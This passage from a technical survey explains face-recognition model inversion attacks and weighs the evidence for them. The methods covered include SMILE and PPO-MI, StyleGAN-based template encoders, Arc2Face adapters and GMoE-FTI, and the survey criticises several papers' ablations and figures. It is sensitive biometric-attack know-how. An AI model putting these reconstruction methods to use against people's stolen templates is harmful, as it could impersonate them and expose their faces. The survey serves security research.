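$$s_{t+1} = \alpha s_t + (1 - \alpha) a_t$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the face change more slowly. The agent earns a reward when the target model assigns either face to the intended person, and a bonus when the two faces get different labels, which encourages it to explore. Shou defines the reward using only the predicted labels, even though the attacker can see the probabilities.

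PPO-MI reached 79.7% accuracy on CelebA, against 76.3% for RLB-MI, but the reported query savings are doubtful. Shou lists 20,000 queries for PPO-MI in one place and 40,000 training episodes in another. Each step of an episode sends two faces to the target model, so 40,000 episodes would take at least 80,000 queries. Shou also reports the 79.7% accuracy for the VGG16 classifier in the text, but the comparison of classifiers lists it for Face.evoLVe and gives 72.6% for VGG16.

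Neither attack learns a mapping from prediction vectors to latent codes. SMILE trains a network in the opposite direction, from faces to predictions, and must repeat its search through that network for every person. PPO-MI trains an agent to move from one latent code to the next, for one target at a time. Both attacks target a label, so they don't use the small probabilities that describe a particular photograph.

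To reconstruct one person, SMILE needs 3,500 queries, far fewer than the 100,000 Targeted Model Inversion needs. SMILE loses this advantage at about 98 people, and it would need 532,500 queries for 530. However, Targeted Model Inversion may be hard to extend to thousands of people. Jeong and colleagues tested it on classifiers of at most 1,000 people. With 8,631, the long tail would leave their encoder with few training vectors similar to those of most people it might have to reconstruct.

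## Encoders that start from face-recognition templates

The many people whom a classifier almost never predicts are not a problem when the leaked output is a template. A recogniser such as ArcFace turns any photograph into 512 numbers, so an attacker can train on any public photograph and does not need look-alikes. *DiffMI* calls this open-set inversion, as opposed to closed-set inversion, where the classifier has a fixed list of people.

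In the usual scenario, the attacker has an enrolled user's template from a stolen database and can send photographs to the same recogniser and read the resulting templates. The attacker wants a face image that the recogniser accepts as that user. The image also shows what the user looks like.

### What a template keeps of a photograph

Developers train a recogniser as a classifier and then discard the last layer. A template is therefore the vector $h$ from which a classifier would compute its logits. Many modern recognisers rescale $h$ and each person's weight vector to length 1, so that only the angle $\theta_j$ between them matters. For a photograph of person $y$, the basic form of the loss is

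$$-\log \frac{e^{s\cos\theta_y}}{\sum_j e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $s$ is a scale factor. ArcFace adds a margin to $\theta_y$ during training, which makes the task harder and packs each person's photographs more tightly together. The loss pulls a frontal portrait and a dim side view of the same person towards the same direction. Anything that differs between the two is a nuisance, so a good template describes the person and drops much of the pose and lighting.

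In *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023) used Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of a picture that most influence a network's output, to see why the recogniser accepted a reconstructed face. The eyes usually mattered most, along with the nose and lips. Hair, skin texture and the general shape of the face often mattered little, so they conclude that templates don't encode these features well.

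An encoder may get the eyes right from the template, but it has to fill in much of the hairstyle and lighting itself. Recovering a person is therefore more distinct from recovering a particular photograph here than it is with prediction vectors. Type II tests suit this task because they compare the reconstruction with a different photograph of the same person.

### The standard design: a small encoder with a critic

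Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel keep the drawing part of StyleGAN3, $G$, frozen and train a small encoder $M$ with two fully connected layers. It takes the template $t$ and eight random numbers $n$ and returns a 512-number code in W:

$$\hat{w} = M(n, t), \qquad \hat{x} = G(\hat{w})$$

Two losses compare the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the public photograph $x$ that produced the template:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pixel} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{template} = \lVert F(x) - F(\hat{x}) \rVert_2^2$$

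The template loss is an identity loss that uses a recogniser $F$ to compare the two faces. If the templates have length 1, the squared distance between them equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A cosine similarity of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.6, and a perfect match gives 0. Training therefore improves nearly the same quantity that a face recogniser uses to verify identity.

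These losses don't tell the encoder where in W to put its codes. The design adds a critic $C$, a network that learns to distinguish StyleGAN's own codes $w$ from the encoder's codes $\hat{w}$. The critic and the encoder train against each other, each minimising its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \mathbb{E}[C(w)] - \mathbb{E}[C(\hat{w})], \qquad \mathcal{L}_M = \mathbb{E}[C(\hat{w})]$$

The critic learns to give low scores to StyleGAN's codes and high scores to the encoder's, while the encoder learns to produce codes that score low. The attacker can produce any number of StyleGAN codes by running random numbers through StyleGAN's mapping network. The critic compares the two populations of codes rather than matched pairs, so the StyleGAN codes don't have to correspond to particular photographs.

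Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested the parts by removing them. The table gives the share of reconstructions from ArcFace templates that ArcFace accepted at a FAR of 0.1%. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which contains 13,233 pictures from the internet.

| Reconstruction losses | With critic | Without critic |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel and template | 86.82% | 0.02% |
| Template only | 80.74% | 0.02% |
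| Pixel only | 0.07% | 0.09% |

Chance is 0.1% here, so four of the six versions recovered no identity. Without the critic, the codes left the region where StyleGAN generates faces, and training failed to converge. Prediction-to-Image works without a critic, probably because it starts from an image encoder that already produces usable codes.

The pixel loss fails on its own for a different reason. An encoder can reduce it by reproducing the average layout without capturing the person's identity. When the template loss supplies the identity, adding the pixel loss gains about six points.

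Leaving out the eight random numbers lowered the success rate from 86.82% to 77.72%. One template can match many photographs with different poses and lighting, and therefore many codes in W. The random numbers let the encoder return different codes for the same template, with a spread like that of StyleGAN's own codes. Without them, it can return only one code per template, which makes it harder to produce codes that the critic scores like StyleGAN's.

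#### Replacing the target's gradients

The template loss needs gradients through $F$, which a black-box attacker doesn't have for the target recogniser. The attacker can use another recogniser to compare the two faces, while the encoder still takes the target's templates as input. For ArcFace templates, using ElasticFace in the loss lowered success from 86.8% to 77.2%. For ElasticFace templates, using ArcFace raised it from 82.5% to 83.4%, so a strong substitute can work as well as the target itself.

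The attacker may also want to enter a different system in which the same person is enrolled. On LFW, two other recognisers, HRNet and AttentionNet, accepted only 28% to 29% of black-box reconstructions from ArcFace templates. Part of this low rate is due to the recognisers themselves, which accept only 78% and 73% of genuine photographs.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel noticed that the encoder did worse on elderly people and people with dark skin, and they blame biases in the data used to train the recogniser, StyleGAN and the encoder.

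### Predicting descriptions of the eyes, nose and mouth

Faces reconstructed from a template alone can have smooth, generic features. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to sharpen these features with verbal descriptions in *CLIP-FTI*. They use CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and text in a shared space, where a picture lies close to a fitting caption.

Each part of the face has a list of possible descriptions, such as different eye shapes. For each public photograph, CLIP picks the closest description of each part, and joining the chosen text vectors gives an attribute vector $s$. A small adapter then learns to predict $s$ from the template. No photograph is available during the attack, so the attack uses the adapter's prediction $\hat{s}$ instead of $s$.

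The encoder combines the template with the predicted attributes by attention, a way of computing a weighted average in which the weights depend on the input. In its basic form,

$$\tilde{s} = \sum_r a_r v_r, \qquad a_r = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $q$ is a vector of length $d$ computed from the template, and $k_r$ and $v_r$ come from the predicted description of region $r$. If the weights for eyes, nose and mouth are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the eyes contribute most to the summary $\tilde{s}$. The encoder joins this summary with the template and random noise, then maps the result to W. Training again uses a critic, a pixel loss and an identity loss, and adds a perceptual loss and a loss for mismatched facial attributes.

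On LFW at a FAR of 0.1%, Dai and colleagues compared their method with the 2023 encoder. The recogniser in the training loss was always different from the one that produced the templates:

| Templates from | Attack | Type I TAR | Type II TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 2023 encoder | 95.0% | 46.6% |
| ArcFace | CLIP-FTI | 99.4% | 81.7% |
| ElasticFace | 2023 encoder | 94.9% | 58.6% |
| ElasticFace | CLIP-FTI | 94.4% | 59.6% |

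The gain is very large for ArcFace templates and almost zero for ElasticFace templates. Transfer to other recognisers follows the same pattern. Success against HRNet rose from 51.6% to 65.2% for faces reconstructed from ArcFace templates, but only from 77.4% to 77.9% for ElasticFace templates.

#### Whether predicted attributes can add information

Dai and colleagues describe CLIP-FTI as the first template attack to use information besides the template. This is true of training, when CLIP sees the public photographs. At attack time the adapter computes $\hat{s}$ from $t$ alone, and a calculation on the template cannot reveal anything about the person that the template didn't already contain. In the notation of information theory, where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another,

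$$I(x; t, \hat{s}) = I(x; t)$$

The attributes can still help by putting existing information into a form the encoder can use more easily, as taking logarithms does for prediction vectors. CLIP also adds general information about which differences between eyes or noses people have words for. But if the template contains no information about the bridge of the nose, the adapter can only predict what is common among people with similar templates, and the reconstructed nose will be sharp but possibly wrong.

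The ablations, again for Type II on ArcFace templates, suggest that even this help was modest:

| Version | Type II TAR |
|---|---|
| No attributes | 46.6% |
| Attributes and template-guided attention, without the two added losses | 50.9% |
| The same with only the attribute loss | 44.5% |
| The same with only the perceptual loss | 64.5% |
| The same with both losses | 72.3% |

The version without attributes has exactly the 2023 encoder's Type II score, 0.4655, so it evidently lacks the two added losses as well. Adding the attributes and attention accounts for about four points. The perceptual loss accounts for much more, and it needs no attributes. Adding the perceptual loss to the 2023 encoder would separate the two effects. The full method scores 72.3% in this set of tests and 81.7% in the main comparison, with no explanation for the difference.

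*GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports the reverse ranking. On ArcFace templates from LFW at the same FAR, the 2023 encoder reached a Type II TAR of 69.8%, compared with 62.8% for CLIP-FTI, so the case for predicted attributes is weak.

Absolute scores vary even more between papers, so only comparisons within one set of tests mean much. For the 2023 encoder attacking ArcFace templates from LFW at a FAR of 0.1%, its developers reported 77.2% success in the black-box setting, Dai and colleagues measured 95.0%, and Shen and colleagues measured 99.9%.

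### Purpose-built generators

Another way to get sharper features is to drop StyleGAN. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) trains separate small generators for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin. A larger network then merges these layers and fills in the rest of the picture. It receives the template a second time so that the merging doesn't weaken the identity. Shen, Gan and Xia report a 25.3% improvement in Type II TAR over three StyleGAN3 methods, including CLIP-FTI. In their survey, 85% of participants found LBFTI's faces more similar to the originals.

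An older purpose-built network, DSCasConv, leads the comparison in *GMoE-FTI* by a wide margin. Its layers enlarge the template step by step into an image, much like the decoder of Yang and colleagues. On ArcFace templates, it reached a Type II TAR of 98.4% at a FAR of 0.1%, against 69.8% for the 2023 encoder. A frozen StyleGAN evidently makes identity harder to reproduce, since the encoder can only choose among faces that StyleGAN can generate.

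StyleGAN provides realism. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, ran reconstructions through a fake-face detector, which easily rejected the blurry, low-resolution pictures from a related convolutional network. The generators in *LBFTI* also produce small pictures, 128 pixels on a side compared with StyleGAN3's 1024. A purpose-built network may therefore be the better test of what a template contains, but a realistic generator is more useful to an attacker who has to fool a person or a fake-face detector.

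### Why an encoder for one recogniser fails on another

All these encoders learn the templates of one recogniser. *GMoE-FTI* asks what happens when the attacker doesn't know which recogniser produced a stolen template. Shen and colleagues sort recognisers into five groups by the geometry that their training loss gives the templates:

| Geometry | What the training loss does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
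| Unit sphere | Rescales templates to length 1 | FaceNet |
| Angle-linear | Rescales the weight vectors but not the templates | SphereFace |
| Strict unit sphere | Rescales both | ArcFace, CosFace, ElasticFace, TransFace |
| Cone | Lets a template's length grow with image quality | MagFace, AdaFace |
| Uniform hypersphere | Spreads people evenly over the sphere | SphereFace+ |

They train one encoder, or expert, for a recogniser from each group. Each expert has the two-layer design with eight random inputs. A separate network, the matching module, estimates the probability $p_k$ that a template came from recogniser $k$. The system averages the experts' codes with these probabilities as weights, and another small network, $N$, turns the average into the final code:

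$$\hat{w} = N\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k(t)\, M_k(n, t)\Big)$$

The single experts give the clearest result. The table shows Type I TAR on LFW at a FAR of 1%, where chance is about 1%:

| Templates from | ArcFace expert alone | Combined system | Did the combined system train on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.99% | 99.82% | Yes |
| FaceNet | 0.94% | 99.74% | Yes |
| MagFace | 0.91% | 92.48% | Yes |
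| ElasticFace | 0.98% | 47.03% | No |
| TransFace | 0.93% | 43.93% | No |
| CosFace | 1.38% | 36.80% | No |
| AdaFace | 1.06% | 47.32% | No |

The ArcFace expert is almost perfect on ArcFace templates but no better than chance on any others, including those from ElasticFace, TransFace and CosFace, which are in the same geometric group as ArcFace. Two sets of templates can both lie on a sphere and still place the same person at unrelated points on it. The five groups therefore describe only the shape of a template space, while the encoder depends on which direction corresponds to which face.

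The combined system gives up some accuracy to handle a wider range of templates. On ArcFace templates, its Type II TAR at a FAR of 1% was 76.1%, compared with 88.7% for its own ArcFace expert alone and 92.9% for the 2023 encoder. An attacker who knows the recogniser and can query it would therefore do better to train a dedicated encoder. The combined system is meant for templates of unknown origin, where even a TAR of 40% would be serious because the attacker needs no access to the recogniser that produced them.

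The system's 47% on AdaFace is hard to explain. No single expert exceeds 2% on AdaFace templates, not even the MagFace expert from the same geometric group, and the merging network receives only an average of the experts' codes. Those codes might contain the identity in a scrambled form, but the network never trains on AdaFace, so it has no examples from which to learn to unscramble it.

The ablations make the result harder to explain. Giving all five experts equal weight lowered the AdaFace score to 1.1%, and feeding the merging network the separate codes and weights without averaging them lowered it to 1.0%. Training all the parts together at the end, which Shen and colleagues present as important for unseen templates, changed the Type I score only from 47.25% to 47.32%. The weights that the matching module assigns to AdaFace templates would help explain the result. Until someone reproduces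 the combination's success, it is much less well established than the failure of the single experts.

### Sending templates into a diffusion model

One response to the failure across recognisers is to translate one recogniser's templates into another's. This became useful once a strong generator could accept templates directly. *Arc2Face* (2024) introduced a version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion that generates a face from a template instead of a written description. It was trained on 42 million face images, using templates from a single recogniser.

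Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, connect other recognisers to this generator with a single linear layer. For each public photograph $i$, they compute the template $t_i$ from the target recogniser and the template $t_i^*$ from Arc2Face's recogniser. The layer, or adapter, is a matrix $A$ of 512 × 512 weights that minimises

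$$\sum_i \lVert A\,t_i - t_i^* \rVert^2$$

After training, the attacker multiplies a stolen template by $A$ and gives the result to Arc2Face. Random noise in the diffusion model determines the details that the template does not specify.

The correct target here is another template, which the attacker can compute, whereas nobody knows the correct StyleGAN code for a real photograph. Training needs no critic and no gradients through a generator or a recogniser.

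On ArcFace templates at a FAR of 0.1%, the adapter beat both the 2023 encoder and a convolutional network, also from 2023:

| Attack | LFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 encoder with StyleGAN3 | 77.1% | 48.6% |
| 2023 convolutional network | 90.7% | 58.1% |
| Adapter with Arc2Face | 95.7% | 86.4% |

The reconstructions transferred well to HRNet, a different face-recognition model. It accepted 76.2% of the LFW reconstructions from ArcFace templates, close to the 78.4% of genuine photographs it accepts, but only 28.5% of those from the 2023 encoder. Much of this advantage must come from Arc2Face, since a linear layer cannot learn to generate images and StyleGAN3 was trained on far fewer faces.

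The adapter also needs little data. With 500 photographs and a third of a second of training, it reached 89.3% on LFW, and with 10,000 photographs it reached 95.7%. Each number in the output depends on 512 weights, so 500 photographs are slightly too few to determine them uniquely. Because so few examples suffice, the relation between the two template spaces may be simple, even though Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues point out that different starting weights and training data leave the spaces unaligned. Other recognisers needed more examples. For HRNet templates, success rose from 48.0% with 500 photographs to 80.6% with 10,000.

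Some reconstructions kept the identity by the recogniser's measure but showed a person of the wrong age, or sometimes the wrong ethnicity. Extreme poses and expressions also caused problems. A few pictures didn't look real, probably because the adapter had produced a template unlike any in Arc2Face's training data. The critic prevents this kind of error in the StyleGAN design.

#### Nonlinear adapters and protected templates

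Han and colleagues replace the linear layer with a small nonlinear network and use another diffusion model, IPA-FaceID, as the generator. The small network is either an ordinary three-layer network or a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, in which each connection learns a curve instead of a single weight.

They took templates from the IRSE50 recogniser and tested the reconstructions against four recognisers at a false acceptance rate of 1%. Feeding the templates to IPA-FaceID without an adapter gave an average success rate of 7.5%. The ordinary network adapter raised this to 81.5% and the Kolmogorov-Arnold adapter to 83.7%, compared with 72.7% for the 2023 encoder. But on low-resolution photographs from LFW, the better adapter scored 63.3%, behind the 65.0% of MAP2V, a StyleGAN search.

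The adapter also worked against four recognisers that disguise the photograph before processing it, with average success rates between 68% and 84%. These systems leave the template unprotected, so an attacker who steals it can ignore the disguise.

Protecting the template itself worked better in some cases. Han and colleagues trained the adapter on templates transformed by three protection methods. The attack's average success rate stayed at 66% against MLP-Hash but fell to 20% against PolyProtect and 28% against SlerpFace. The remaining success against the latter two came mostly from one lenient recogniser, MobileFace, which still accepted many of the faces. In the MLP-Hash test, everyone shared one random transformation, which the adapter could learn like any other template space, whereas PolyProtect gave each person different parameters. The weak result for MLP-Hash may therefore be due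 more to the shared transformation than to the method.

#### How much identity the generator can draw

Even a perfect translation helps only if the generator can reproduce the person's face. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) shows this with a more general diffusion model, which takes an image's CLIP vector instead of a face template. Untranslated templates didn't produce faces. Translated ones did, but the cosine similarity to the original person was only 0.04 to 0.16. Using the original photograph's true CLIP vector, which eliminates translation error, raised the similarity only to between 0.10 and 0.17. CLIP vectors capture general appearance, and this generator loses most of what distinguishes one person from another.

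Arc2Face did better in the same test, with an average similarity of 0.24 by ArcFace and 0.28 by AdaFace, but fell well short of a genuine match. These figures are hard to reconcile with its 95.7% success on LFW. In the tests of Dai and colleagues, ArcFace needed a similarity of about 0.28 on CelebA-HQ photographs to keep the FAR at 0.1%, so reconstructions averaging 0.24 would fail more often than not. The photographs were different, and thresholds vary between collections and versions of a recogniser, but the gap is large enough that Arc2Face's success on LFW may not carry over to other photographs.

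## Why some encoder designs work better than others

The usual explanation for the success of encoder attacks is that a disentangled latent space makes identity easier to place, since an encoder can set the shape of a nose without changing the hair, and that only a carefully structured encoder can map a classifier's output to the right part of that space. Liu and colleagues combine these two ideas. In their view, Prediction-to-Image works because StyleGAN and their encoder complement each other.

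Ablations can test these premises by removing or replacing one part of a system and measuring how much worse the result gets. They isolate that part's effect only if everything else stays the same. The published ablations give little support to the premise about structured encoders and mixed support to the one about disentanglement. The training signal for identity and the choice of training photographs, which neither premise covers, had large effects.

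### Losses that track identity

Liu and colleagues retrained their encoder with one loss missing at a time:

| Loss removed | Attack accuracy | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.271 |
| Regulariser | 0.47 | 0.266 |
| Parsing | 0.46 | 0.268 |
| Perceptual | 0.44 | 0.278 |
| Pixel | 0.42 | 0.264 |
| Identity | 0.03 | 0.263 |

Without the identity loss, accuracy falls almost to zero, but LPIPS improves slightly. The faces still resemble the target's photographs in general appearance, but the evaluation classifier no longer recognises the person. The other four losses evidently train the encoder to produce a plausible portrait, but not one identifiable as the target.

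The smaller differences are hard to interpret. In a test on $n$ people, an accuracy of $a$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For $a = 0.49$ and 300 people, the number in Liu and colleagues' query count, that is about 3 percentage points, so a loss that seems to raise accuracy by 2 or 3 points may have no effect. Adding a second perceptual loss, which compares the pictures at several scales, lowered accuracy to 0.39.

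Template encoders also depend on an identity signal. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's encoder recovered no identity when trained with a pixel loss alone but worked well with a template loss alone. The two systems differ in input, encoder and generator, so their agreement is good evidence that the identity signal matters. However, both systems use face-recognition networks to provide the identity signal and the test score. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to score well on such networks. Having people compare faces made with and without the identity loss would show how much.

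Targeted Model Inversion trains its encoder without an identity loss, but its later search depends on a surrogate that can distinguish between people. When Jeong and colleagues used a surrogate trained from scratch, the attack often lost the person's identity. An attack therefore needs some signal that differs from person to person, but that signal doesn't have to come from ArcFace.

### Training on the right photographs

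Replacing the selected look-alikes with random pictures cut the accuracy of Prediction-to-Image from 0.59 to 0.34. Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pictures the same, so less data doesn't explain the drop. LPIPS hardly changed, at 0.249 compared with 0.246, so the portraits again had about the same visual quality but matched the right person less often.

Liu and colleagues blame flat prediction vectors, but a mismatch between training and attack may also be responsible. The attack feeds the encoder vectors from strong look-alikes, and an encoder trained on few such vectors has to extrapolate. This could also explain why one-hot vectors and large artificial increases in the target's score fail.

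Mixing in StyleGAN-generated faces mattered far less. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from 0.715 to 0.705. This difference is well within sampling error for a test of a few hundred people, though Liu and colleagues call it a clear decline.

### How little structure the encoder needs

Replacing the whole Prediction-to-Image encoder with fully connected layers lowered accuracy only from 0.49 to 0.45. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the encoder's structure is important, but the drop is barely larger than the standard error. Fully connected layers produce no intermediate image for the regulariser to compare with the photograph, so the test may also have removed the regularisation loss, which would account for about 2 of the 4 percentage points.

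Yang and colleagues' 2019 decoder scored 0.07 against the same target model. The simplified encoder therefore keeps about nine tenths of Prediction-to-Image's lead over that decoder, so most of the lead must come from the generator, the losses, the selected photographs and the averaging of codes.

The arithmetic of a classifier's last layer suggests why a simple encoder is enough. For a feature vector $h$, the logits are $Ah + b$, with one row of weights in $A$ for each person, and the logarithms of the probabilities differ from them only by a constant $c$:

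$$\log p = Ah + b - c$$

With 1,000 people and 512 features, this gives 1,000 equations for 513 unknowns, the features and $c$. The equations normally determine $h$, and the solution is linear in $\log p$. A single linear layer could therefore turn unrounded probabilities back into the feature vector, which is what a face recogniser would store as a template. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel need only two fully connected layers to map a template into StyleGAN's latent space. The later adapter for Arc2Face uses a single linear layer, although its generator already accepts templates.

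The argument fails for a classifier that distinguishes 50 people, which gives only 50 equations for the same 513 unknowns. No encoder, however elaborate, could then recover $h$ exactly. An encoder would have to infer the rest from what it learned about faces in general.

Starting the image encoder from random weights also lowered accuracy only a little, to 0.44, and LPIPS improved slightly, to 0.266. With pretrained weights, the encoder doesn't have to learn everything from prediction vectors, but it can evidently learn most of what it needs without pretraining.

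### What StyleGAN contributes

Changing the generator reduced accuracy much more. Liu and colleagues replaced StyleGAN with the conventional GAN from RLB-MI, the reinforcement-learning search, and added a linear layer to give the encoder's output the right length. Accuracy against a VGG16 classifier fell from 0.715 to 0.125.

The conventional GAN can produce usable faces of these people, since RLB-MI scored 0.659 with it against the same classifier. The main problem must therefore be mapping the prediction vectors to the right latent code. This supports the idea that StyleGAN's latent space is easier for an encoder to map into, but it doesn't show that disentanglement is the reason.

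Averaging may also explain why Prediction-to-Image failed with the conventional GAN. The method averages the codes of several look-alikes, which could cause problems even if the individual codes were good. Conventional GANs usually draw each entry of a code from a standard normal distribution, and in a space of $d$ dimensions nearly all such codes have a length close to $\sqrt{d}$. The average of nine unrelated codes is only about a third as long, so it falls in a region almost never sampled during training. In StyleGAN's W, codes near the centre still produce clean faces. Comparing the two generators on single prediction vectors would help separate the causes.

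Targeted Model Inversion doesn't average codes, and it lost much less when Jeong and colleagues replaced StyleGAN with UNet-GAN:

| Attack | Attack accuracy | Feature distance (lower is closer) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Model Inversion with StyleGAN | 34.08% | 0.2950 | 20.67% |
| Targeted Model Inversion with UNet-GAN | 22.01% | 0.3254 | 20.63% |
| MIRROR, black-box | 20.26% | 0.3564 | 6.13% |

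Jeong and colleagues attribute most of the lower accuracy to UNet-GAN's entangled latent space, which has no equivalent of W. But the swap also changed the generator and the surrogate, which they built from half of UNet-GAN's discriminator. A worse surrogate alone could explain the lower accuracy, because they had already shown, by testing with the real target model, how much the surrogate limits the attack.

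Coverage changed by only 0.04 percentage points, far less than the standard deviation of 1.26 points across eight runs with StyleGAN. The attack therefore captured about as much of the variety among a person's photographs without a disentangled latent space, although it identified the person less often.

StyleGAN doesn't help every attack. RLB-MI and the label-only search BREP-MI normally use conventional GANs, and Jeong and colleagues got worse results when they used StyleGAN instead.

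#### The variant with one linear layer

A variant that combines StyleGAN with a single linear layer scores 0.005 instead of 0.715, which is the strongest apparent evidence for a structured encoder. Liu and colleagues conclude that even a powerful generator is of little use without a good encoder.

However, this variant also drops every loss except the pixel loss, and it uses one-hot vectors during the attack instead of averaging the codes of look-alikes. In other tests, either change alone made the attack fail, so the score would be close to zero with any encoder. The test with fully connected layers is much better evidence about structure, and there the score dropped by only 4 points.

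### Z, W and W+ in a search

In *MIRROR* (2022), An, Tao and colleagues compared latent spaces using the same generator. They ran white-box searches for 100 people in one ResNet50 classifier, with and without clipping the extreme values in each code. Besides Z, W and W+, they tested Z+, which gives each generator layer its own random code.

They scored naturalness with NIQE, which measures how far a picture's statistics lie from those of natural photographs. They also showed people pairs of results and asked which looked more like the target. One picture in each pair always came from MIRROR's standard setting, W with clipping:

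| Space searched | NIQE (lower is more natural) | People who preferred W with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 3.77 | 54.8% |
| Z with clipping | 3.87 | 54.8% |
| Z+ | 3.65 | 55.5% |
| Z+ with clipping | 3.75 | 66.0% |
| W | 3.80 | 73.3% |
| W with clipping | 3.46 | (standard setting) |
| W+ | 3.99 | 86.0% |
| W+ with clipping | 3.57 | 78.4% |

Disentanglement alone does not explain the results. Unclipped W performed much worse than the standard setting, while Z, which is less disentangled than W, nearly matched the standard setting. Every code in a Z search passes through StyleGAN's mapping network before it reaches the part that draws the face, so the search stays within the region that the network uses. A search directly in W can leave that region.

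Ordinary clipping in W works badly because the codes there have an irregular distribution. The mapping network ends with a leaky ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. An and colleagues call the space just before this operation P, and each number there follows a bell curve. MIRROR therefore converts each code back to P, clips it there to within one standard deviation of the mean, and converts it forward again. For example, if a number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in P, a value of −0.6 in W corresponds to −3 in P, which MIRROR clips to −1 and converts to −0.2 in W.

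The form of the restriction matters as well. When An and colleagues replaced clipping with a penalty on codes far from the average, the share of results that a second classifier assigned to the right person fell by 25.5 percentage points, although both methods worked in the same latent space.

### Why W+ can fail in a search and work with an encoder

W+ did worst in MIRROR's comparison, yet Prediction-to-Image uses it successfully. MIRROR found that a search in W+ easily reached a very low loss while producing unnatural pictures. The loss depends only on the probability of one label, and many strange pictures can make that probability high, as adversarial examples show. W+ has many free values, which makes such pictures easier to reach. Clipping each layer's code makes the pictures more natural, and clipped W+ had the second-best NIQE score in the table. But people still judged clipped W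 the better likeness 78.4% of the time. Even when each layer's code is normal by itself, the combination can produce a high probability for the label without showing the right person.

Prediction-to-Image solves a different problem during training. It adjusts the encoder's weights $\theta$ to make reconstructions match many known photographs:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(G(E_\theta(p_i)),\, x_i\big)$$

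A picture that only produces the right classifier output would have a high loss here, because it must also match the photograph's colours, visual features, facial parts and identity. The encoder also uses the same weights for every photograph, so it can't optimise the code for each one separately.

These limits also apply during the attack. A vector of $k$ probabilities has only $k - 1$ free values, so for 1,000 people the encoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most 999 dimensions in the 9,216-dimensional space W+. An average of several outputs can lie off that surface, but only between points on it, while a search can reach any point in W+.

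In Prediction-to-Image, the losses that compare photographs seem to be enough to keep the codes in a usable region without a critic. The accuracy of 0.44 from random weights is evidence against the pretrained image encoder doing this. No single loss seems essential for producing a normal-looking face, since LPIPS stayed between 0.263 and 0.278 when Liu and colleagues removed each loss in turn.

Template encoders depend more on a critic, and the 2023 encoder recovered no identity without one. *Face Identity Disentanglement via Latent Space Mapping* (2020) describes a similar problem in a system that predicts W codes for combining one person's identity with another picture's pose and expression. In a two-dimensional plot, 10,000 predicted codes overlapped with StyleGAN's own when the system used a discriminator for codes, but lay in a clearly different region when it didn't.

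One possible reason for the difference is that Prediction-to-Image uses perceptual and parsing losses, which the 2023 template encoder lacks. They penalise a distorted eye or mouth more directly than a pixel loss does. Training the template encoder with these losses but without a critic would test this explanation.

A critic that keeps training against the encoder is also more useful than a fixed discriminator that scores finished images. An and colleagues found that StyleGAN's discriminator gave some blurry reconstructions higher realism scores than real photographs. Removing the discriminator loss from an earlier GAN-based search made little difference to its results.

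#### Whether W+ is better than W for an encoder

Liu and colleagues kept W+ in all their ablations except those that replaced the generator, so they did not isolate its contribution. Template encoders do well in W. Dai and colleagues also use W, and argue that their predicted facial attributes make up for the flexibility lost by not using W+.

*In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023), which studies how to reconstruct known photographs, compares the ordinary W space of a 256-pixel StyleGAN with the latent space of a retrained generator, which is 14 times larger. The larger space gave more accurate reconstructions, but images interpolated between two codes got worse. For Prediction-to-Image, W+ could therefore help with individual faces but hurt when the attack averages several codes. Training the same encoder once for W and once for W+ would show which effect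 is stronger.

### Adjusting features inside the generator

*A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes IF-GMI, a white-box search that goes beyond W+ and changes the feature maps passed between the generator's layers. If a large space were a problem in itself, IF-GMI should do even worse than a search in W+.

IF-GMI first selects codes that already give the target person a high probability and improves them. It then works through the generator in stages, adjusting one internal grid and the layer codes together at each stage. A limit on the total change keeps each grid close to its starting values.

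In an ablation on 100 people from CelebA, the internal features raised accuracy from 0.803 to 0.947. They also lowered FID, a measure of how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, from 43.6 to 37.5. The extra freedom therefore made the pictures more recognisable and more realistic.

Qiu and colleagues credit part of this to the limit on the total change, but without it accuracy was still 0.945 and FID was almost the same. The good starting codes and the order of the stages probably restrict the search enough. The search starts from a face that already fits and first adjusts the grids that control broad structure, so it is less likely to produce a strange picture than if it changed everything at once.

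The risk returns deeper in the generator. In a second test, Qiu and colleagues adjusted only one internal grid at a time:

| Internal grid adjusted | Attack accuracy | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None, latent codes only | 0.713 | 46.5 |
| After block 1 | 0.766 | 44.6 |
| After block 4 | 0.833 | 46.2 |
| After block 7 | 0.829 | 57.0 |
| After blocks 1, 2 and 3 in turn | 0.846 | 43.0 |

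Between blocks 4 and 7, accuracy stays about the same while realism gets much worse. The later grids contain more numbers and control finer details, so the search can use them to raise the classifier's score without making the face more natural. An and colleagues found the same weakness in W+.

Qiu and colleagues describe the two tests as having the same setup, but the scores differ by 9 or 10 points. Using the internal features raises the score by a similar amount in both tests (14.4 and 13.3 points), so this gain is more reliable than the absolute scores.

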